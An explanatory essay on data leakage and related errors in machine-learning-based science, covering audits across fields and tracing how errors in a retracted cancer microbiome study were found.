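# Do experts catch errors in machine learning findings? Evidence and lessons for automated research

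## What the errors are and what it means to catch one

Machine learning builds a predictor from examples. A researcher gives a program a table of past cases, each with a set of measurements (the features) and a known outcome (the label), and the program searches for a rule (the model) that predicts the outcome from the measurements. Scientists in medicine, genomics, political science, ecology and many other fields now use such models as evidence. If a model can predict which patients will develop a disease, or which countries will fall into civil war, its accuracy becomes the finding, or a large part of it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, contrast this use with engineering, where a rough idea of a model's accuracy is often enough to decide whether to put it into a product. A scientific claim needs a more reliable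 estimate, because if the reported accuracy is too high, the claim may be false even though the program ran without a fault and every number in the paper matches its output.

### How researchers measure accuracy

A model can memorise the cases it was trained on, so its accuracy on those cases is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. Researchers therefore usually split the data at random into a training set, which they use to build the model, and a test set, which they keep hidden until the model is final. Accuracy on the test set is their estimate of accuracy on future cases. When data are scarce, they often use cross-validation instead. They divide the data into, say, five equal parts, train on four and test on the fifth, repeat until each part has been the test set once, and average the results. The average is trustworthy only if, in every round, they redo from scratch each step that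 learns from the labels.

Many studies report accuracy as AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Models often differ by a few hundredths, which researchers call points.

### Overfitting, shortcuts and leakage

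A model overfits when it fits the noise of one dataset and does worse on new data. A model that has memorised the records of 200 patients will classify those 200 perfectly but may do no better than guessing on the next patient. An untouched test set exposes this. A series of analysis choices can also overfit, and if the researcher bases those choices on test scores, the test set no longer reveals the overfitting. Roth (2026) measured the effect in *Which Leakage Types Matter?* by running correct and faulty versions of the same analysis on 2,047 datasets. Picking among model configurations by their test scores added 0.040 to the AUC on average. Running the same model with ten random seeds (the arbitrary numbers that fix a program's random choices) and reporting the best result added 0.045. The gain from seeds vanished once a dataset had about 5,000 rows, so small studies are most at risk.

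A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a feature that predicts the label in the data at hand but has no real connection to the thing studied. The standard example is a model that recognises cows by the grass they stand on and fails when a cow appears on a beach. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) distinguish shortcuts from overfitting by where each one fails. An overfitted rule fails on an ordinary test set, but a shortcut passes because a random split puts the same grass behind the cows in both the training and test sets. In a toy experiment, they trained a simple network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, so it did very well on new pictures of the same kind but no better than chance when the shapes moved.

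A well-documented case comes from medicine. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems but 0.815 on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. A good part of the 0.931 came from telling the two hospitals apart. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against about 1% of the others, and a network could identify an image's hospital more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the joint test set. The original network had also learned something about pneumonia, since its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, where identifying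 the hospital doesn't help.

The Indiana test is an example of external validation, which means testing a model on data from a place, time or population that was not used to build it. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that some researchers misuse the term by splitting one dataset in two and calling the second half external. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) points out that success at one new hospital does not show that a model will succeed at the next.

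Leakage, finally, occurs when a model receives information in training or testing that it would not have in real use, which makes its measured accuracy too high. A model that "predicts" high blood pressure from a patient's prescriptions for blood pressure drugs has this fault. The literature does not clearly separate leakage from shortcuts, and a single mistake, such as the pneumonia network's, can be both. Geirhos and colleagues treat that network as shortcut learning, while Kapoor and Narayanan list it under leakage because the test images came from a different population than the claim required.

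### Three groups of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields and sorted the leakage into eight types in three groups. A checker needs different knowledge to catch the errors in each group.

In the first group, the training and test data are not cleanly separated. The researcher may have had no test set at all, may have prepared the data or selected the features using every case, or may have left duplicates on both sides of the split. Oversampling is a typical cause. When a disease is rare, researchers often balance the data by adding copies or synthetic variants of the few sick patients. If they do this before the split, near-copies of test patients end up in the training set. *Data leakage detection in machine learning code* illustrates the mistake with a short program that oversamples the entire dataset before splitting it. Spotting the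 mistake takes a methods expert, someone trained in statistics or in building and testing models. The expert usually needs the code, because a paper that lists "oversampling, feature selection, five-fold cross-validation" doesn't show whether the data were split first.

The second group consists of illegitimate features, which a model should not have because they stand in for the outcome or become available only after it. Kapoor and Narayanan give no subtypes, because judging whether a feature is legitimate depends on the problem and requires domain knowledge. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, for example, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three models to predict death in hospital using only the diagnostic codes that hospitals finalise after discharge for billing. All three reached AUCs of about 0.97, better than published models that used far more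 information. The most predictive codes included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. The researchers divided admissions by date and kept patients in the training data out of the test data, so the split itself introduced no leakage. A statistician who did not know when the codes are assigned would take them for ordinary diagnoses.

Some of these features would puzzle a physician too. In one of the three models, a code for superficial injury to the cornea ranked 17th in importance, although such an injury isn't fatal. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians record such minor complaints when a patient is stable, so patients with the code are likely to live.

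Software can find duplicates and flag a feature that predicts suspiciously well, so Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) overstate the problem in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* when they write that no statistical method can point out leakage. But a flag doesn't show whether the feature is a discovery or gives away the answer, and that can depend on what the finding claims. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a 2026 review, describes many models that take in the laboratory values by which doctors define the disease. Such a model may be useful for automatic classification, but it is very weak evidence that a computer can predict kidney disease in advance. Telling the two apart requires a domain expert, someone trained in the subject the finding is about.

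In the third group, the test set does not come from the population the scientific claim is about. The test data may be older than the training data when the claim concerns the future. Training and test cases may also be related. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that aimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images but tested the model on other images of the patients it had trained on. Or the sample may be skewed, as in autism research that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Catching these errors takes both kinds of expertise. For example, a biologist knows that proteins come in families, but it may take a methods expert to recognize that a random split can put members of the same family in both the training and test sets. Sometimes even both kinds of expertise are not enough, because nobody knows how the cases depend on one another. Ordinary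 testing does not help either. Roth found that training on data from the future raised the AUC by an average of 0.023 in 14 datasets with genuine time stamps, and random cross-validation does not reveal this increase because it mixes the dates.

### Noise that looks like a discovery

A simulation in a standard statistics textbook shows how much a first-group error can distort a result. The simulation uses 50 samples in two equal classes, say ill and healthy, and gives each sample 5,000 measurements that are random noise. No classifier can do better than a 50% error rate on new samples. A seemingly reasonable procedure selects the 100 measurements that correlate most strongly with the label across all 50 samples, then uses cross-validation to estimate the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on them. This classifier gives each new sample the label of the known sample most like it.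 Over 50 runs, the average estimated error rate was 3%.

The mistake is in the first step, which chooses the measurements using all 50 samples, including the ones that cross-validation later holds out. With 50 samples, the correlation between a noise measurement and the label has a standard deviation of about 0.14 (one divided by the square root of 49), so the top 100 out of 5,000 will show correlations of roughly 0.3 or more by luck. The textbook reports that in ten of the samples, drawn at random, the chosen measurements still had an average correlation of about 0.28 with the label. The average should have been zero, but those ten samples had helped to choose the measurements and so could not provide a fair test.

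To fix the error, the researcher sets aside the held-out samples first in each round, then picks the 100 measurements using only the remaining samples. The correlations in the held-out samples then average about zero, and the apparent discovery disappears. A paper would describe both versions in the same words, "we selected 100 features and estimated error by cross-validation". The textbook reports that this mistake has appeared many times in leading journals.

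Most leaks do far less damage. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, planted five kinds in eight datasets and compared each faulty run with a clean run on the same split:

| What the planted leak did | Average change in AUC, in points |
|---|---|
| Replaced categories with average outcomes computed on all the data | +2.42 |
| Selected features on all the data | +1.93 |
| Copied a fifth of the test cases into the training set | +1.52 |
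| Rescaled the measurements using all the data | −0.01 |
| Filled in missing values using all the data | −0.11 |

The effects varied widely around the averages. The first leak added almost 10 points on one dataset and nothing on another where the clean model was already near perfect. Rescaling also had little effect in Roth's much larger collection, changing the AUC by at most 0.005. Selecting features on all the data had a negligible effect in that collection's typical datasets, but added 0.018 where the number of features was large relative to the number of rows. Sharma had added at least 150 columns of noise to every dataset for the feature-selection test, which probably explains why the effect is so clear in the table. Someone who discovers that a paper's authors rescaled their data before splitting it has therefore found a real breach of procedure, but very likely one that doesn't change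 the result. Finding out whether a leak matters requires rerunning the analysis without it.

### When someone catches an error

A paper's authors have the first chance to catch an error, before they submit, and they have all the code, data and logs behind the paper. Unfortunately, leakage usually looks like a good result. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) notes that it tends to appear as unusually high accuracy rather than as a visible fault.

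Reviewers are the next people who could catch an error, and they mostly have only the text. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, journals often do not require authors to disclose code or data during review, and checking them takes more time than reviewers can usually give. Their Princeton University project page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, states that nobody could have caught the errors in four studies of civil war by reading the papers. One of those errors was an illegitimate feature, so domain knowledge is not always enough without the code and data. Review can still improve an analysis. Zech and colleagues ran their hospital-only comparison after outsiders had reviewed the work.

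After publication, any reader may notice an error. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues responded to a 2018 paper on a model that predicted high blood pressure with an AUC of 0.870. Five of the model's six most important predictors were common drugs for high blood pressure, and the list was in an appendix.

The last chance to catch an error comes when a model is put to use. A hospital that tried to run a model on discharge codes would soon find that the codes do not exist while the patient is still in the hospital. Engineers rely on use to expose such errors, and they are commonly advised to release a model on a small scale first. Much of science lacks this check, because a model that supports a claim in a journal may never make a prediction that anyone depends on.

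An error is fully caught only when someone notices it and then corrects the analysis, withdraws the claim or stops relying on it. Noticing an error does not always lead to this. The documentation of MIMIC, a public database of hospital records, warns researchers against using an admission's diagnostic codes to predict what happens during that admission. Ramadan and colleagues nevertheless found that 37 of 92 studies making such predictions with MIMIC data had used the codes. The letter about blood pressure drugs was a first step towards catching an error, since it asked the original authors for a new AUC with the leak removed.

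How good a given check is at finding errors is a separate matter, and the measure for it is the detection rate:

detection rate = errors found ÷ errors actually present

To measure the share of faulty papers that reviewers catch, we need to know how many papers were faulty, which is harder to count than how many the reviewers caught. Suppose reviewers flag 12 faulty papers in a batch of 200. They found 80% of the faulty papers if there were 15, but only 10% if there were 120, and the record of their work looks the same in both cases. Published surveys of leakage cannot provide that total. Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound, partly because most of the reviews they drew on examined papers and not code.

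Planting the errors avoids this problem. An experimenter who has put ten leaks into a set of analyses can count how many of the ten a person or a program finds. *bioLeak* (2026), a package for the statistical language R, comes with a simulation study of this kind, in which one of its tests reliably detected several forms of leakage at moderate sample sizes. A fair trial also includes sound analyses, because a checker who objects to everything would have a perfect detection rate. The rate applies only to the errors in the trial. Sharma observes that real leakage is often harder to deal with than planted leakage because several mechanisms can be at work together, so a check that does well on single, planted leaks may do worse on the errors that scientists make by accident.

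## How many published findings carried errors that experts had missed

The published record gives a count of the faulty papers that got through, but not the rate at which experts detect errors, because it omits errors that reviewers caught before publication. In each counted paper, the authors had missed the error or thought it harmless, and if the paper appeared in a journal, the reviewers had let it pass too.

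### The Princeton survey

The best-known count comes from a 2023 article by Kapoor and Narayanan, which reported 294 affected papers in 17 fields. They compiled it from 22 reports by researchers who had found machine learning errors in their own fields, instead of inspecting hundreds of papers themselves. By May 2024, the list on the Princeton University project page had grown to 41 reports covering 648 papers in 30 fields. Roth still cited that count in May 2026.

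*The Hunt for Data Leakage Reviews* (Jerdee, 2025), a Princeton undergraduate thesis that Narayanan advised, used language models to narrow 5 million papers down to 1,000. The search doubled the number of papers with known leakage and pointed towards thousands more, so the earlier totals evidently depended on how thoroughly people had searched.

A total also means little without the number of papers checked. Twenty of the 41 reports on the Princeton list give that number, and the table shows nine of those twenty.

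| Field | Papers reviewed | Papers with a pitfall | Share | Leakage found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 171 | 156 | 91% | Illegitimate features, training on later cases, related cases in training and test sets |
| Radiology (2022 review) | 50 | 39 | 78% | Several types, including no test set and illegitimate features |
| Computer security | 30 | 22 | 73% | Several types, including no test set and illegitimate features |
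| Genomics | 41 | 23 | 56% | Features selected on all the data |
| Neuropsychiatry | 100 | 53 | 53% | No test set, data prepared all together |
| Political science (civil war) | 12 | 4 | 33% | Data prepared all together, illegitimate features, training on later cases |
| Radiology (COVID-19) | 62 | 16 | 26% | No test set, duplicates, skewed samples |
| Software engineering | 58 | 11 | 19% | Training on later cases |
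| Neuroimaging (2021 review) | 122 | 18 | 15% | Related cases in training and test sets |

Together, the twenty reports cover 1,014 papers, of which 560 (55%) had a pitfall. The other 21 reports, which don't give the number of papers reviewed, add only 88 affected papers. Seven of those reports concern a single paper each, such as the letter about blood pressure drugs. The law review alone accounts for 156 of the 648 papers on the whole list, nearly a quarter.

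The 55% is the share of papers with at least one pitfall in fields that someone chose to examine, so it is not an estimate for machine learning research in general. People who review a field for errors probably suspect that it has some. Kapoor and Narayanan also searched for reports of errors, so they had no reason to list a review that found none.

On the other hand, the list also omits fields that nobody has examined. Most of the listed fields are medical. Kapoor and Narayanan strongly suspect, in a 2024 post on their newsletter AI Snake Oil, *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, that this is because medical researchers put more effort into checking earlier work, since mistakes in medicine can do particular harm. They think the true number of affected papers is vastly higher than 650, because systematic checks in many fields find leakage in most of the papers sampled. Of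 the twenty reports that say how many papers they checked, eleven did find a pitfall in more than half.

Kapoor and Narayanan's own study of civil war research shows how much the reports could have missed by relying mostly on the text.

### Civil war prediction

Some political scientists use features such as a country's GDP, its poverty rate and whether it is a democracy to predict where and when a civil war will break out. They long relied on logistic regression, a decades-old method that gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the sum into a probability. Then several papers reported far better results with more complex models, such as the random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Some of these papers claimed near-perfect performance.

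Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 papers in a systematic search. They kept the 12 that focused on predicting civil war, tested their models on separate data, and shared all their code and data. They read the code as well as the text of these 12 papers, and when they found an error, they corrected it and reran the analysis.

Four of the 12 papers had errors, all due to leakage. All four had appeared in top-ten journals of political science and international relations. Muchlinski and colleagues filled in missing values in the training and test data together. Colaresi and Mahmood, and separately Wang, incorrectly reused a dataset with filled-in values. Kaufman and colleagues included features that stood in for the outcome. After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In Wang's, their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. The comparison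 somewhat favoured the complex models, because political scientists had designed the logistic regressions to explain past wars rather than predict new ones.

The four papers with errors, out of 12 reviewed, were the only ones that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. Every paper in the review that supported the field's most striking conclusion was therefore wrong about it. This may well be common, because leakage makes results look better, which leads to bolder claims. A field's errors may therefore be concentrated in the papers that get the most attention.

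The case also shows that averages can mislead. In Sharma's experiments, filling in missing values using all the data changed the AUC by only about a tenth of a point on average, but related mistakes were enough to produce a false finding in the civil war papers.

Kapoor and Narayanan could check only authors who had shared everything, and there is little reason to think that authors who kept their code private made fewer mistakes. Counting leakage also leaves out other errors. Nine of the 12 papers compared models without any significance test or measure of uncertainty. Blair and Sambanis, for example, reported an AUC of 0.85 for their model, but their test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 and found that the model was not significantly better than the models it was reported to outperform. A stated interval can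 also be unreliable. Roth found that the 95% intervals researchers usually compute from cross-validation contained the true value only about 55% of the time.

### COVID-19 imaging

In 2020, researchers rushed to build models to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviewed such work that appeared between 1 January and 3 October of that year. The search returned 2,212 papers, and 319 were judged relevant after a full reading. Only 61 described their methods well enough for a detailed review. The reviewers, who included clinicians and algorithm developers, concluded that none of the models in those 61 papers was of potential clinical use.

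In 16 of the papers, the comparison group came from a public collection of pneumonia X-rays of children aged one to five. The papers often omitted the children's ages. A model trained on these X-rays and on those of adults with COVID-19 could score well by telling children from adults rather than by detecting the disease.

Other errors came from what Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein datasets", which are older public collections combined and released under new names. A researcher who used two of them could easily put the same X-ray in both the training set and the test set. One paper claimed external validation on a dataset that already contained both of its training datasets. Even without duplicates, a model could learn to recognise where an image came from. Roberts and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers removed the lungs from the X-rays, and a model could still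 identify the source collection with an AUC of at least 0.92.

How many of these papers count as faulty depends on the measure used. The Princeton list, which covers only leakage, records it in 16 of 62 papers, or about a quarter (it cites a later version of the review with one more paper). Roberts and colleagues also used a standard questionnaire about bias in prediction models and found that 54 of the 61 papers, close to nine tenths, had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. The other seven did not give enough information to rule it out.

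Neither figure includes the 258 papers excluded for poor documentation. Of the 215 excluded papers on deep learning (large neural networks), 132 did not adequately explain how the final model was chosen, a step where overfitting to the test set can occur. Some of the excluded papers came from prominent journals such as *Radiology* and *Cell*, whose reviewers had accepted them without the details that readers would need to check the results. But Roberts and colleagues also included preprints, which authors post before review, so their findings are better evidence of what authors missed than of what journal reviewers missed.

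### How far leakage changes a result

A count of pitfalls does not distinguish harmless errors from those that invalidate a finding. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, measured how much errors change results in brain imaging. They used connectomes, which record how strongly activity in each pair of brain regions rises and falls together, to predict age, reasoning test scores and the severity of attention problems in children and young adults. They ran correct and faulty versions of each analysis on four datasets and compared the correlation *r* between predicted and actual values. An *r* of 0 means the predictions are useless, and an *r* of 1 means they follow the actual values perfectly.

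The table gives their results for a dataset of about 400 to 600 participants.

| Analysis | Attention problems | Reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct analysis (*r*) | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Change when features are selected on all the data | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Change when a fifth of the participants are duplicates | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
| Change when relatives fall on both sides of the split | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
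| Change when background variables are adjusted for on all the data | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

The correct analysis could not predict attention problems at all, but selecting features on all the data, including the test data, made the model appear to predict them moderately well (*r* = 0.48). The same mistake hardly changed the results for age, which is strongly related to the brain data. Leakage therefore inflated performance most where the true effect was weakest. This is a concern for research on brain and behaviour, where true effects are often weak.

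Some leaks inflated measured performance only slightly or not at all. Correcting for differences between scanning sites on all the data changed *r* by at most 0.01, and adjusting for background variables on all the data made the models look worse than they were. Splitting relatives between the training and test sets had little effect because most participants had no family members in the dataset. When Rosenblatt and colleagues restricted another dataset to pairs of twins, splitting the pairs this way raised *r* by 0.02 to 0.04.

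Small samples made the effects much less predictable. With 100 participants from the largest dataset, the effect of splitting up relatives on the reasoning prediction ranged from −0.34 to +0.25 across repeated runs, compared with −0.12 to +0.13 with 400 participants. All these figures come from fairly simple models, and Rosenblatt and colleagues expect neural networks to suffer more because they can memorise data.

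The 648 entries on the Princeton list, then, are not necessarily false findings. According to the project page, a reproducibility failure can mean that the evidence falls short of the accepted standard, or that a claim holds only in narrower circumstances. Many entries involve errors in data preparation, which often did little harm in Roth's experiments. Others involve errors in feature selection or duplicated data, which can produce a finding where no real effect exists.

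### Audits from 2025 and 2026

In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) audited research in their own field, which uses machine learning to predict which parts of a program are likely to contain bugs. They drew 101 papers at random from an estimated 1,585 published between 2019 and 2023, so they did not pick papers within the field because they suspected errors. Two auditors read each paper and looked for nine kinds of issue. They found 427 issues, with a median of four per paper, and only one paper had none.

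That total makes the field look worse than it is, since 208 of the issues concern reporting. For example, 82 papers had no link to the code and 50 were behind a paywall, neither of which makes a result wrong. More seriously, in 31 papers the researchers either had not tested their model on unseen data or had not made clear whether they had. In 43 cases, which may overlap with those 31, a reader could not tell whether the model was better than guessing. Frequent citation was not a sign of quality. Two papers contained phrases such as "novel insects" where the writer must have meant "new bugs", and other researchers had cited both.

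Studies of EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, show higher rates of leakage in the strict sense. *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (Khan, Sweet and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 101 highly cited papers on recognising emotions from one public dataset and found at least one of four errors in 88 of them. The most common was to cut each one-minute recording into short pieces and scatter them across the training and test sets. When Khan and colleagues reproduced this error on the same dataset, accuracy rose from about 53% with whole recordings to over 90% with six pieces per recording and nearly 100% with sixty. When they kept all the pieces of a recording in the same set, accuracy stayed at around 52%.

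They then fitted an EEG cap to a watermelon, recorded from it for over an hour and gave the recordings random labels, which no model can truly predict. Tuning the model's settings on the test data still raised accuracy from 50.5% to 77.6%, and cutting up the recordings inflated it in the same way as with the human data.

Khan and colleagues judged the papers almost entirely from their text, since only eight came with accessible code. They conclude that reviewers should have been able to catch the errors, unlike those in the civil war papers. That conclusion is plausible for the cut-up recordings, which many authors described openly. It is less certain for the other errors. Khan and colleagues counted a paper as faulty when its wording gave them reason to believe it contained a mistake, and they admit that this took many judgement calls.

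*Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* (Racz and Csukly, 2026) found similar problems in 61 of 95 papers on diagnosing schizophrenia. The median best accuracy was 97% in analyses with leakage and 86% in those without. Data and methods also varied between teams, so the gap alone doesn't prove that leakage was responsible. But six papers tested their models with and without leakage on the same data, and average accuracy fell from 99% to 88% when each person's recordings were kept together. Specialists had overlooked the problem too. None of the four recent systematic reviews that Racz and Csukly cite considered leakage, although more than 45 papers had reported accuracies of 95% or higher.

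The same mistake recurs in research on Alzheimer's disease. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* (2025) reports that only two of 44 studies met all three of its requirements for credible results. A brain scan yields many image slices, and in one experiment the review describes, accuracy dropped from 94% to 66% once the researchers stopped putting slices from the same person in both the training and test sets.

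The highest rate comes from research on language models. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) examined all 72 papers on language models and security that leading conferences had published in 2023 and 2024, and found at least one of nine pitfalls in every paper. The rate is high partly because the pitfalls are broadly defined. One is failing to say exactly which version of a model was used. Another is testing a model on public data that may have been in its training data, which outsiders often cannot check. Unlike most audits, *Chasing Shadows* also recorded whether researchers seemed aware of the pitfalls in their own papers. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls they contained.

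These audits give no sign that practice had improved by 2023 or 2024. Destefanis and colleagues looked for a trend over their five years and found none. Warnings do not seem to be enough, as Ramadan and colleagues found with discharge codes. It is too early to say whether the 2023 survey changed anything, because most of the papers in these audits came out before it or soon after. A later review, *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* (2026), reports that about 31% of the studies it covers used slices or patches of scans, and that few of those that fed them to neural networks reported whether the researchers had kept each person's images together. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted in their AI Snake Oil post that the problem would get worse before it got better, because scientists were adopting machine learning faster than their fields could learn to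 check it.

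## Three published findings and how their errors came to light

Audits count errors but rarely record how anyone came to suspect a particular paper. Three prominent cases are documented well enough to trace from the first doubt to the outcome. All three papers appeared in *Nature* or *Nature Human Behaviour* between 2017 and 2020.

### Microbes in tumours

A few microbes cause cancer, such as human papillomavirus in the cervix and the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in the stomach. In March 2020, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues made the much broader claim in *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* that most major types of cancer have their own microbial signature, both in the tumour and in the patient's blood. Their data came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of DNA and RNA sequences covering 33 types of cancer. Their models each distinguished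 one type of cancer from all the others, and most were 95 to 100% accurate. The paper, which was key to the founding of the start-up Micronoma, suggested that a blood test for microbial DNA could diagnose cancer.

A sequencing machine reads DNA in short fragments, called reads, and nearly all the reads from a human tumour are human. Poore and colleagues kept only the reads that earlier software had failed to match to the human genome, then used a program called Kraken to look for them in a database of about 60,000 microbial genomes. Kraken assigns a read to a microbe if the two share a stretch of at least 31 DNA letters. The result was a table of read counts, with a row for each sample and a column for each genus (a group of related species). Because the samples came from different sequencing centres, Poore and colleagues adjusted the counts to remove differences between centres, a step called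 normalisation. They trained their models on the normalised values.

The critics first questioned the biology. In *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure*, Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer (2023) looked up the microbes the models relied on most, using a list that Poore and colleagues had posted on a public website. The top feature for prostate cancer was a microbe from seafloor hydrothermal vents. For bladder cancer it was a bacterium that lives on seaweed, for cervical cancer a grapevine virus, and for a cancer of the eye a bacterium that causes disease in coral.

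Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer then joined a group at Johns Hopkins University led by Steven Salzberg. The laboratory of one of the group's members had originally developed Kraken. In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) accept that implausible microbes were not a fatal flaw in themselves. To find out where the microbes came from, they needed the raw counts, normalised values and code, all of which Poore and colleagues had made public. They also downloaded the original sequences for 1,255 samples from three types of cancer.

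#### Human DNA counted as bacterial

Many of the supposedly non-human reads turned out to be human. When Gihawi and colleagues compared them with a newer, complete human genome, they found another 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample on average, depending on cancer type. The Kraken database had no human genome for these reads to match, but it had many unfinished "draft" genomes of bacteria. Earlier work had shown that thousands of such drafts contain stray pieces of human DNA. Human reads matched those pieces, so Kraken counted them as bacteria.

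In 156 bladder samples, the average number of *Streptococcus* reads fell from 560,000 in the original data to 36 in the reanalysis, and the average for *Mycobacterium* fell from 411,000 to 6.

Gihawi and colleagues traced the cause in a single bladder tumour, for which the original data showed 327,985 *Streptococcus* reads. They found one when they used a database of finished microbial genomes and the human genome. They then built a database from all 10,270 *Streptococcus* genomes available in 2016, including drafts, and left out the human genome. About 1.43 million pairs of reads now matched *Streptococcus*, but 98.1% of the matching reads also matched human DNA. Adding the human genome to this database cut the matches to 10,792.

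#### A signal made by normalisation

The second error would have undermined the models even if the counts had been right. Gihawi and colleagues illustrate it with *Hepandensovirus*, a genus of viruses that infect crustaceans. It was the most important feature in a model for adrenocortical carcinoma, a rare cancer of the adrenal gland. In the raw data, only one of the 17,625 samples had any reads from the virus. That sample had two reads and came from another group, so a model could not have learned to recognise adrenocortical carcinoma from the raw counts. After normalisation, however, 71 of the 79 adrenocortical tumours had exactly the same value, 3.078874655, and very few other samples had a value that low.

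| *Hepandensovirus* data | Adrenocortical tumours | All other samples |
|---|---|---|
| Number of samples | 79 | 17,546 |
| Samples with a raw count of zero | 79 | 17,545 |
| Samples with a normalised value of 3.078874655 or less | 71 | 77 |

A model could therefore apply a very simple rule:

*if the normalised value is at most 3.078874655, classify the sample as adrenocortical carcinoma*

The rule selects 148 samples, and 71 of them (48%) are adrenocortical tumours, although these tumours make up fewer than one in 200 samples overall. Those 71 are 90% of all the adrenocortical tumours. The tumours contained no trace of the virus, so all the information the rule uses comes from the normalisation.

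Gihawi and colleagues could show that the normalisation had created this signal, but not exactly how. *Rethinking the tumor microbiome* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives a likely explanation. Ten of the cancer types, including adrenocortical carcinoma, came from a single sequencing centre at the University of North Carolina, so correcting for the centre partly meant correcting for cancer type. The method also turned zeros into other numbers, which the correction could then shift by different amounts for different centres. If this account is right, the error was a form of leakage, in which the correction for sequencing centre added information about the label to the features.

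Poore and colleagues argued in their first reply that a difference of 0.006 between normalised *Hepandensovirus* values was not significant. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer answered that a machine learning model can base a rule on a tiny difference if that difference consistently separates one type of cancer from the rest.

Gihawi and colleagues then tested how accurate a model could be using only such artificial signals. They selected samples and genera for which every raw count was zero, replaced the zeros with the normalised values, and ran the original code on the resulting table of 12,803 tumours and 66 genera. Across 32 types of cancer, the median model found 94% of the tumours of its type and correctly rejected 90% of the others. Fourteen of the 32 models matched or beat the published ones on the area under a curve of sensitivity against specificity. This is the strongest evidence in the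 case because it shows that the published method could produce high accuracy without any microbial data.

A reviewer came close to finding the problem before publication. According to Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer, the authors produced the most strictly filtered version of their data solely to answer a reviewer's concerns. But this version went through the same normalisation, and it was the one in which the crustacean virus ranked first for adrenocortical carcinoma.

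#### The authors' defence and the retraction

Members of the original team published a long defence in February 2024. Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, made several arguments:

- The normalisation method had never received the type of cancer as an input.
- Only about 1% of the genomes in their Kraken database contained any human DNA, and removing every genus with an affected genome made little difference to the models.
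- The complete human genome that the critics used did not exist when the original team did its work.
- Within individual sequencing centres, models trained on raw counts did as well as models trained on normalised values.
- Newer methods, including the critics' own, still revealed differences between types of cancer.

The first argument does not rule out leakage, because the method could pick up the type of cancer indirectly from the sequencing centre. Even a low rate of contamination can matter when there are so many human reads. Zhu and colleagues describe a sample from a different study in which nearly all of the 54,641 reads assigned to a fungus matched two short stretches of mislabelled human DNA, 897 and 557 letters long. The authors may be excused for using older tools, but that does not make the counts correct. The comparisons within centres and the new analyses are stronger arguments,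 because they suggest that some differences between cancers may not come from the normalisation. However, they do not account for the accuracy that Gihawi and colleagues obtained from empty data.

*Nature* asked experts to review the criticism and the reply, and retracted the paper on 26 June 2024, more than four years after publication. According to the retraction notice, reproduced on the website Retraction Watch, the concerns affected some of the findings, and the corresponding conclusions were no longer supported. All the authors agreed to the retraction, but Rob Knight, the corresponding author, maintained that the paper's major conclusions were true, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*.

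#### Papers that inherited the data

Other papers had cited the study 610 times by the time it was retracted. Gihawi and colleagues list more than a dozen that used its data. One presented a model of breast cancer survival based on microbes that included a genus found in deep-sea vents. Another, based on the inflated raw counts, reported different microbial communities in the breast tumours of Asian, Black and white women. Researchers who used the data could have analysed it correctly and still reached a false conclusion.

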